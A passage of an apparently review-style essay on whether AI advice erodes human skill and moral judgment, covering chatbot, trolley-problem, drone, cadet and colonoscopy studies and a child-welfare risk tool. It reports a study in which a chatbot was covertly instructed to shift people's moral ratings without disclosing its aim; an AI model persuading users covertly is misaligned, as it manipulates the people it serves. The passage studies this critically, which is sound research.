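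The researchers also predicted people's final scores from how well they had done while the button was available. These predictions were too high for people who had used the button and too low for people who had not. A hospital that judged its doctors' readiness for an outage only by their performance with the AI switched on could make the same mistake and overestimate how well the heaviest users would cope.

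### Judging news stories over four weeks

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether news stories were true and followed them for four weeks, whereas the fraction, reading and puzzle experiments each took a single sitting. The task is also closer to the judgment people need at work. Fractions and logic puzzles have rules that lead to the answer, but people judging a news story have to weigh how plausible it is, who might have made it up, and whether the picture looks right.

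The 67 people in the final sample took part in sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session they saw four headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated, and judged them alone. They discussed each one with a chatbot that looked up evidence and tried to persuade them of the correct answer, then judged it again. Finally, they judged new stories without the chatbot.

When people were wrong at first, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations with the chatbot, and their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. The researchers had removed six stories that their system misclassified, so the chatbot was nearly always right.

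Over the month, people's accuracy on the new stories at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last. Nearly all of the drop came from fabricated stories, while accuracy on real ones hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, because if they had simply become more willing to believe everything, they should have done better on the real stories.

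But Rani and colleagues had no group that judged stories for a month without a chatbot, so their study can't show how much accuracy fell for reasons unrelated to AI. People may have become bored, or the stories in the last session may have been harder to judge.

The scores from the beginning of each session are a partial substitute, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks by then. They were 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers infer that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the larger fall after using the chatbot came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness. If so, the study is more evidence against lasting deskilling than for it. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so people may have recovered fully or not at all.

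The study does show that people did not learn much from a month of conversations with a chatbot that explained its reasons, though many of them thought they had. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who began sceptical and came to trust the AI. One of them said in the last session that the AI had taught them to check a story against several sources.

People whose chatbot asked guiding questions did somewhat worse during the conversation but better alone afterwards. The questions may explain this difference, but the researchers looked at 21 features of the conversations, so some would probably have shown a pattern by chance.

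### Practice at moral questions

The tasks in these experiments all had correct answers, which may affect the results as well as the scoring. Liu and colleagues showed people the solution whenever they got a problem wrong, so the control group could learn from each mistake. Doctors usually get no such correction in cases like the ventilator case. If doctors without AI learn little from these decisions, doctors who hand them to an AI system miss out on less learning. If an experiment found no gap between the two groups, the reason could be that neither had learned anything.

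Giving up is also harder to detect in a moral case. Researchers can count the fraction problems that people skip, but a doctor who stops thinking about the breathless patient still has to do something, and the easiest thing is to do what her son demands. The notes would record a decision to ventilate, but not that the doctor never asked what the patient had told the nurse. Researchers would have to study the reasons doctors give, or how long they spend on the case, to find out whether earlier AI help made them give up sooner.

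The difference between answers and hints is probably the finding that best carries over to medicine. A doctor can ask an AI system whether to ventilate a patient, or ask whose wishes the team has not yet considered. A doctor who asks the second question still has to weigh the decision, which is the part of the work that people in these experiments seem to have missed when they asked for answers.

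### What carries over to experienced professionals

These experiments mostly show what happens to people who are learning a skill or returning to it after a long break. Doctors with twenty years of experience will not forget how to read an X-ray because they used AI for fifteen minutes. The results are therefore more relevant to trainees who have always had AI than to consultants who trained before it existed.

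Fractions are an intermediate case, because most adults learned them once and rarely use them. The control group had done 11 or 12 problems by hand before the test, so they were warmed up, while people who had copied answers were not. This may explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues gave people only three problems after removing the AI, too few to show whether they would have caught up by the tenth. A doctor who has relied on scores for months might likewise do badly with the first few patients of an outage and then recover. Those patients could still be harmed, but the doctor would not have lost the skill permanently.

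Experienced people sometimes have to learn new things too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower on a later test without AI, and had not finished the task significantly faster. Similarly, a senior doctor may never learn to use a new drug or treat an unfamiliar disease alone if an AI system explains what to do each time.

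The largest gap in this evidence is on long-term effects. People in the experiments by Liu and colleagues used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, so the effect might have disappeared by the next morning, or might build up over years of daily use. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data on millions of interactions from a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It links AI to less study time and less learning, but it did not assign students to use AI and relies instead on differences in how easily AI could solve each problem and whether students were supervised.

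*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that early studies of AI do not establish a decline that persists after the help ends. A convincing test for experienced doctors would randomly give half of them an AI system for a year, then test everyone without it on the first day after it is removed and again a few weeks later. The colonoscopy studies in a later section come closer to this test because they observed experienced doctors at work over months, but they did not assign the doctors at random.

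## Experiments on moral decisions made with AI advice

When researchers take an AI system away from students, they can count how many maths problems the students then solve. Moral decisions can't be scored this way, so most experiments on AI and moral judgment have measured whether advice changes people's verdicts. But the question that matters when the system is off is whether advice has left people less able to reach a verdict.

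Suppose a doctor plans to ventilate a breathless patient but decides not to after an AI system advises against it. The doctor's verdict has changed, but their capacity for moral judgment is intact if, in the next case, they can still notice a conflict between what a patient wanted and what a relative demands, weigh the two, and defend a decision without advice. The system may even have helped by pointing out something the doctor had overlooked. Another doctor might agree with the system in every case for years, so that it never changes a verdict, and gradually stop thinking about patients' wishes at all. Researchers who compared only verdicts would miss this second effect.

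### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They started a new conversation each time and varied only the wording of the question. ChatGPT gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind.

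A week later, they recruited 1,851 people in the United States and showed each one of these answers, followed by a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Some people learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others read that it came from a moral adviser.

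In both versions, people found the sacrifice more acceptable after advice in favour of it than after advice against it. On the bridge, 63% of people given ChatGPT's advice in favour of pushing the stranger thought it right to do so, compared with 25% of those given advice against it. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT made little difference.

These figures probably overstate the shift. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They planned this restriction in advance, and it makes sense for a study of how people use advice. But it leaves out people who skimmed or forgot the advice, which presumably affected them less.

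The researchers also asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. As a total, that could be about right, because advice in favour changes nothing for someone who would have pushed the stranger anyway. If nobody reacted against the advice and the groups were the same size, a gap of 38 percentage points between them means that ChatGPT changed only about 19% of the verdicts in the bridge dilemma.

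Participants' answers about whether they would have made the same judgment without advice suggest that they often failed to recognize its influence on them. Each answer implied a verdict that the participant thought they would have reached alone. If participants had known when the advice swayed them, these imagined verdicts would not have depended on which advice they read. But the imagined verdicts did follow the advice, and when participants knew it came from ChatGPT, they followed it about as closely as the actual verdicts did. Participants were readier to see the influence on others, since only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

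A doctor whose AI system goes down may have strong views on when to ventilate a patient but not know which of those views came from the system.

### Advice with and without reasons

ChatGPT's answers came with arguments, which might have persuaded people to change their minds. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* by repeating the bridge dilemma with 1,269 people who passed the same two checks. Some read the full answer, and others read only the recommendation.

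| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right after advice for it | After advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues think that people find a dilemma unpleasant, take any advice as a way out, and justify the choice to themselves afterwards. Ratings from people who had followed the advice partly fit this explanation. These people rated ChatGPT as having less moral authority than the moral adviser, but found the same advice more plausible when it came from ChatGPT.

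If that explanation is right, these people were mainly unwilling to decide. Most adults can form an opinion about pushing a stranger off a bridge, but many will apparently let someone else decide if they can. When no advice is available, they can't do that, and they may decide perfectly well themselves. Neither experiment tested this, because every participant received advice.

By the time of the second experiment, in May 2023, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, in effect giving no recommendation. In their earlier paper, Krügel and colleagues had suggested that chatbots should decline such questions, but they doubted this would be enough, because everyday dilemmas are subtler and a chatbot may not recognise them. For example, a doctor might ask an AI system for the right ventilator settings for a breathless patient and get them without being prompted to ask first whether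 the patient wants a ventilator.

An experiment in Russia suggests the opposite about the effect of giving reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six actors posing as participants, most of whom answered first. Two more groups believed they were hearing an AI system, but a researcher was playing recordings in a robotic voice. For one of these groups, the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning to each answer. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers that most people would reject.

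Venerina and colleagues report that people conformed to the AI with reasons about as much as to the six humans, and less to the AI without reasons. This is hard to check because of how they describe the scoring. They used the group that answered alone as the baseline and wrote the actors' answers to contradict it, yet they count answers closer to the baseline as more conformist, which would reverse the finding if read literally. They also do not compare the other three groups with the baseline, so the size of any shift is unclear.

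Participants gave their answers both aloud and on a private form, and comparing the two does not depend on that score. In the group with human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without reasons. People who went along with the humans often did so only in public. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI with reasons had changed people's minds. It may have, but one would also expect matching answers from people who were never swayed and saw no need to be polite to a machine.

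The two studies may have found different effects of giving reasons because the Russian participants could learn more about the adviser. In the bridge experiment, people got one piece of advice on one question, so they couldn't tell whether the adviser was usually sensible. The Russian participants got one odd answer after another, and some of those given no reasons said in interviews that they thought the AI was badly trained. A sentence about minimising harm could make the same odd answer look like a considered position, at least to someone with no time to examine it.

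### Military cadets and a robot adviser

People in these experiments met their adviser minutes before deciding, whereas a doctor may have used the same AI system for years. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a strategy course. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human. The adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

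At the end of the course, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose who would die. Their five options ranged from letting all the soldiers and no civilians die, about six million deaths, to letting all the civilians and no soldiers die, about four million deaths. The other three divided the deaths between the two groups. Cadets chose once without advice, again after their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

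The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 cadets (48%), and the proportion was almost the same whether it came from the robot or the human. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their choices again. By the end, about two-thirds of all the cadets had the same choice as at the start, about a third had one that protected civilians more, and one cadet had one that protected them less.

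Tossell and colleagues describe the second change as a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. But the cadets moved back only after the adviser recommended it, so they may have followed advice twice. A group that received only the first recommendation and then chose again would have helped to distinguish these explanations. All the cadets got the recommendations in the same order. The second may have worked so well because it came last, or because it agreed with what cadets learn about protecting civilians. The researchers also say that nearly half of the 30 changed lastingly, but the cadets made their final choice straight after the final recommendation.

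About half the cadets did not change their choice after the first recommendation. Many of those who resisted said that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. Some compromised by moving towards fewer deaths but refusing to let all the dead be civilians. Several objected to the source of the advice. One wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." A cadet with a human adviser wrote, "He's an idiot", and another could not remember who the adviser was.

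Despite these objections, the robot's group as a whole was no harder to sway than the human's. But the study had so few cadets that it could have missed a fairly large difference between the robot's influence and the human's.

Other research also suggests that distrust of machines is a weak defence. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used readers' dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column. Of people who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% would have preferred advice from a human expert to advice from an AI such as ChatGPT. Of people who read advice from both, with the sources labelled, 53.2% favoured the human's advice. The first group was asked whom they would go to for advice and the second which advice was more useful, so the wording may explain part of the drop. Still, a doctor who says they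 would never take moral advice from a machine may change their mind after reading some.

The cadets made their first choice without any advice, after three months of working with either a robot or a human, and the two groups chose almost identically. If working with a robot had made cadets more inclined to decide by the number of lives saved, the effect was too small to show in 62 people. This is only modestly reassuring, because the robot had helped with intelligence and targets rather than moral questions. The cadets also had not faced the dilemma before the course, so nobody knows whether either group had changed.

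### Decisions about whether to kill

Some decisions with high moral stakes depend on a question of fact. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants. In each round, participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

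The robot told people that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

These participants probably agreed that killing civilians by mistake is terrible. They were uncertain about what they had seen, and they deferred most when they were least sure. So the experiments show automation bias about a fact, much like a doctor accepting a wrong pneumonia score, and provide little evidence about whether people defer to AI on questions of value. Participants did show some moral caution. They were less willing to reverse an identification when they had first taken the target for civilians and a reversal would have meant moving towards firing.

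In a hospital, it is easy to confuse deferring to an AI system about facts with deferring to it about morals. A doctor who withholds a ventilator because an AI system puts the patient's chance of survival at 5% may have thought carefully about what she would want at those odds. If the figure is wrong, the decision may be wrong too, even though the doctor's moral judgment was sound.

### Whether deciding first protects people

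The cadets and the drone participants all made a choice before they saw any advice. About half of the cadets then changed their choice, and the drone participants reversed most of the identifications that the robot disputed. Hospitals that have doctors decide before seeing advice might therefore find that doctors still change their decisions afterward.

People may be less swayed by an AI if they have first made several decisions of their own, rather than just one. In the first experiment of *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked 91 people to make ten choices about which of two patients should get a donated kidney. One patient would live longer, and the other had more children to support. The researchers then showed each person a randomly chosen statement saying that an AI model had found that they cared a lot about life expectancy, or a lot about dependants.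 The statement had no detectable effect when people made the same ten choices again in a different order.

In a second experiment with 322 people, the statement came before any choices. People who read that they cared more about life expectancy favoured the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% for people who read no statement. That difference just missed statistical significance, and the opposite statement had no clear effect.

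Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the first experiment had formed their own rule over ten decisions, which made them harder to influence. By the same reasoning, a consultant who has decided dozens of ventilator cases should be harder to sway than a trainee who has always had advice. But the comparison between the experiments is rough, because the researchers also changed the patients and the wording, and telling people what they care about is gentler than telling them what to do.

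### Moral ratings two weeks after a chatbot

The closest evidence on moral judgment after the AI is gone comes from a University of Hong Kong study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated eight mildly bad acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

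After rating each act, the person talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to shift the rating. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up excuses such as pressure on the wrongdoer or harm that could be undone. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up foreseeable harm and neglected duties. It mostly asked questions and never disclosed that it was trying to change the rating. For the other four acts, a control chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats.

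Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the same eight acts without any chatbot.

| Acts | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

(Only 26 people appear in the second row because the others had not rated any of the relevant acts below 5.)

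Teng and colleagues stress that the effects were larger after two weeks than on the first day. The standardised effect for leniency, for example, rose from 0.83 to 1.05. But the ratings did not differ significantly between the two occasions, so the results are better evidence that the change lasted than that it grew. The average ratings also stayed on the same side of the midpoint. People who had thought an act quite wrong came to think it somewhat less wrong, but on average they still did not approve of it.

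The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. The study may therefore not apply to decisions at work, since someone can soften a moral opinion without changing what they would do about it.

The researchers also conclude that participants did not realise they were being influenced. They base this on participants finding the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it, so asking participants directly whether they noticed any influence would have been more informative.

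#### How much of the change was persuasion

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. This makes the result harder to interpret, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate the same thing twice. An unusually high first rating is partly due to chance, so the next one will probably be lower.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control acts into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Straight after the conversation, ratings had not changed significantly in either group, so this kind of drift does not explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, ratings of the control acts that started above 5 fell significantly, although nobody had argued for leniency. Ratings of the acts that the chatbot had argued about stayed the same over that period.

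Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But some of it could have worn off while ordinary drift moved the ratings in the same direction as the persuasion, hiding the loss. Comparing the first and last ratings of persuaded and control acts that started equally high would test this, but they do not report that comparison.

People in the control conversations talked about dogs and cats, so they did not spend five minutes thinking about the manager and the relative. Perhaps anyone who thinks about such a case for that long sees arguments on both sides and moves towards the middle. A chatbot that discussed the act without pushing in either direction would have shown how much of the change came from thinking alone.

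If people changed their verdicts because they had thought harder, the study is hardly evidence that the chatbot damaged their judgment. Even if the chatbot persuaded them, they could still rate all eight acts alone two weeks later. The researchers did not ask them for reasons, give them new cases, or test whether they noticed a moral problem that nobody had pointed out. The study therefore shows that a verdict can outlast the conversation that produced it, although there is some doubt about how much of it lasts, but the researchers did not measure people's capacity to judge.

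These participants also received advice unlike ordinary moral advice, because the researchers had designed the chatbot to oppose whatever each person thought. An AI system that tends to agree with its users would shift their views less, although it might give them fewer occasions to reconsider.

### The missing test of moral reasoning

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a study that also included a later test without AI. In it, 124 people first judged a set of dilemmas alone. A week later, they judged the dilemmas again after discussing each one with a language model that had a built-in moral leaning. After another two weeks, they judged them alone once more. The researchers estimated how strongly people leaned towards keeping moral rules and towards producing the best overall outcome. These are leanings rather than skills, so philosophers would disagree about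 whether a person who comes to care more about outcomes now judges better or worse.

The quality of people's reasons is a better measure of capacity. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), participants chose between swerving, staying on course and leaving the matter to chance, and wrote down why. They then discussed the dilemma with other people or with a supportive or contrary AI teammate, and answered again. The researchers scored reasoning by the share of argumentative moves in which someone backed up or qualified a claim. But the study took place in a single session, so participants could repeat reasons they had just heard.

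No study seems to have tested people's moral reasoning before they used an AI adviser for months and again after it was taken away. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* cites one empirical classroom study on moral deskilling. It found a modest link between AI and students' development, which the reviewers think fits the idea that AI displaces human contact and reflective work. But the study was quasi-experimental, so the students may have differed in other ways.

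Moral deskilling, in the sense of losing the ability to make moral judgments without AI advice, therefore remains untested. The experiments on verdicts are not evidence for or against it, because people who follow advice may be fully able to do without it, and a few minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to weaken an ability that people have used since childhood. No one has shown that people give up sooner on a moral case after AI help, as some did on fraction problems.

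The verdict experiments make it plausible that people keep an AI system's standards after it has gone. An experiment on a task with correct answers found a similar effect. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images with help from an AI system that made systematic errors, then sorted more without it. They kept making the same kind of error, and the errors also spread to ambiguous images. The researchers suggest that people had learned a new rule from the AI. If they had only been struggling to take back control of the task, their errors should have become less frequent over time.

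Doctors who have used an AI system for moral advice could keep repeating its errors after it is switched off. Suppose a hospital finds that its system has given too little weight to what patients said before they became too ill to speak, and switches it off. The doctors may still decide promptly and give reasons, but continue to give those wishes too little weight. An outage drill would not reveal this, because nobody would hesitate. The hospital would have to review decisions made since the system was switched off and check whether anyone had asked what the patient wanted.

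## What happened in workplaces when systems were wrong, absent or withdrawn

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, and little depended on the answers. Workplace researchers can follow experienced people through months of AI use, when their decisions affect real patients and families. But these researchers have less control, because the mix of patients changes from month to month and employers rarely introduce software at random. There are few such studies, and the most informative are about colonoscopy.

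### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless the doctor removes them. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so hospitals use this share, the adenoma detection rate, to measure doctors' performance. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp.

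*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, and doctors could tell from the marks on the screen whether it was on. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done on days without AI in the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

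The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). This was a fall of about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers also expressed the change as an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma fell from 0.40 (226 to 569) before to 0.29 (145 to 503) after, a ratio of 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. Adjusting for differences between the doctors and for the patients' age, sex and symptoms brought the ratio to 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

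If AI caused the fall, these doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found them. That would be a serious harm to patients on days without AI, but it would not necessarily show a lasting loss of skill, because the doctors still had AI on other days and nobody tested them after it was permanently withdrawn.

The detection rate also does not show what went wrong. Doctors may have become worse at recognising flat adenomas, or may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI, which would be closer to unwillingness than to inability. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy while AI was on. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which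 would have helped to distinguish these explanations because a hurried search takes less time.

### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Doctors find more adenomas in men and in older people, so these two changes would affect the detection rate in opposite directions. Adjusting for both made almost no difference to the result. The age adjustment was crude, though, because it only separated patients under 60 from the rest. Doctors found adenomas in 15% of the younger group and 36% of the older one.

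The suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, may matter more. It freed appointments for other patients, and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies that qualified for the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. People who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas. The reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records of 37% of the patients in the main comparison, so the researchers could not fully check this.

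The results on days with AI make it more plausible that the patients changed. With the software running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on AI-free days but less than the 28.4% before any of them had AI. If the patients were the same, doctors must have become so much less attentive that even working software did not make up for it. But the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate with or without AI. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors, so it can't show which explanation is right.

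The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not a significant change on its own. About two-thirds of the overall fall therefore came from five people who had started with unusually high rates. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that these rates might have been unusually high and then moved back towards normal.

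Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, list several published objections to the study. One is that neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas (larger or more abnormal ones) fell significantly, which they consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

That objection is weaker than it sounds for the first of the two measures, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy. This fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, as did the detection rate. The fall just missed statistical significance because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas are better evidence for the objection, as their average hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But they are so rare that the confidence interval is still consistent with a fall of almost half.

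Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but dispute what it means. In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, they call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when software reliably looks for polyps, doctors may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel and judging which growths matter. In their view, this is dangerous only if a hospital does not preserve the skills its doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else. Skills that are useful only when the software is on also would not help a patient whose adenoma goes undetected on a day without AI.

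In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. Sánchez (2026) similarly classes the evidence as a "signal" in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, meaning that it comes from a single study or from a design that leaves room for other causes.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

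In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after AI is removed. Between November 2021 and June 2025, thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They aimed for at least 100 in each phase, and the analysis covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

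The six experienced doctors had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted how often each group found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

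Neither group got significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six found polyps less often than at the start and three more often, as one would expect if their skill had not changed.

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on but apparently taught them little. Their results in the last phase overstate how much they kept of what they gained with AI, because two doctors who had found many polyps from the beginning performed more than half of the group's colonoscopies, while three others performed only 14, 17 and 25. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

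These results are reassuring, but every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so anything else that changed over time could have hidden a loss. This matters most for the inexperienced doctors, whose last phase came on average 17 months after their first. They should have improved in that time anyway, and without a comparison group that never had AI, nobody can tell whether they improved as much as they would have without it.

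The experienced doctors may also have relied very little on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked using it. Doctors who pay little attention to an aid keep practising the skill themselves, so removing the aid would not reveal much about whether reliance weakens the skill.

An average over a whole phase could also hide poor performance in the first week after the AI was withdrawn. Even the least experienced participants had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so the study doesn't show whether newcomers who train with AI ever acquire the skill.

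### How far the two colonoscopy studies disagree

One study's main finding is that doctors got worse, and the other's is that they did not. The findings conflict less in a direct comparison of the experienced doctors.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm |
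| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, with AI on others | After the AI had gone |
| Patients with a find | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two intervals overlap at odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.89. For doctors who start at about 28%, an odds ratio in that range means a fall of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points, which would be compatible with both studies. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published intervals. This suggests a real difference but does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

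The Polish odds ratio is adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, whereas the Norwegian one accounts only for differences between doctors. This hardly affects the comparison, because the Polish odds ratio was 0.70 before that adjustment.

A real difference is still possible, and Pedersen and colleagues propose a reason for one. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days throughout, so its influence on them was always recent, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If people search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone, both results could be correct. Brief outages of a tool in regular use would then be a greater risk to hospitals than a permanent shutdown. Neither study tested this explanation, and doing so would require following the same doctors from days with AI into the weeks after its removal.

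The studies may also have reached different results because the Norwegian one did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to overlook. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, the Norwegian study could not have detected a similar loss. The Polish figures for advanced adenomas did not fall, which is consistent with this. In that case, the harm to patients would also be less than the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% suggests, because small adenomas rarely become dangerous. But the Norwegian doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and such estimates vary considerably between doctors.

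A third study gives some support to the more hopeful reading. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced detection software and found that their detection rates without it did not decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas appeared to learn faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

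Based on these studies, experienced doctors seem unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill after months of using AI, but a small loss or a temporary lapse in attention remains quite possible. The studies also cover a narrow skill. Spotting a polyp mostly requires noticing it, and doctors know throughout the examination that this is their task. The detection rate doesn't measure other kinds of judgment, such as deciding what to do about a frail patient who might not survive the removal of a large polyp.

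### Call workers who saw the wrong risk scores

In the colonoscopy studies, doctors knew when the AI was off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes what happened at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people used a system that kept running but was sometimes wrong because of a fault.

Workers at the hotline take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. For every child in the case, the tool uses official records to estimate the chance that the child will be placed outside the home and the chance that someone will call about the child again. The worker sees the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for placement, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker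 who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

The county later found that the live system had been using some wrong inputs. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some families' scores were based on incomplete histories. The researchers recalculated the score each worker should have seen and compared it with the one on the screen. Most of the errors were small, but some moved a case across the threshold for a mandatory investigation.

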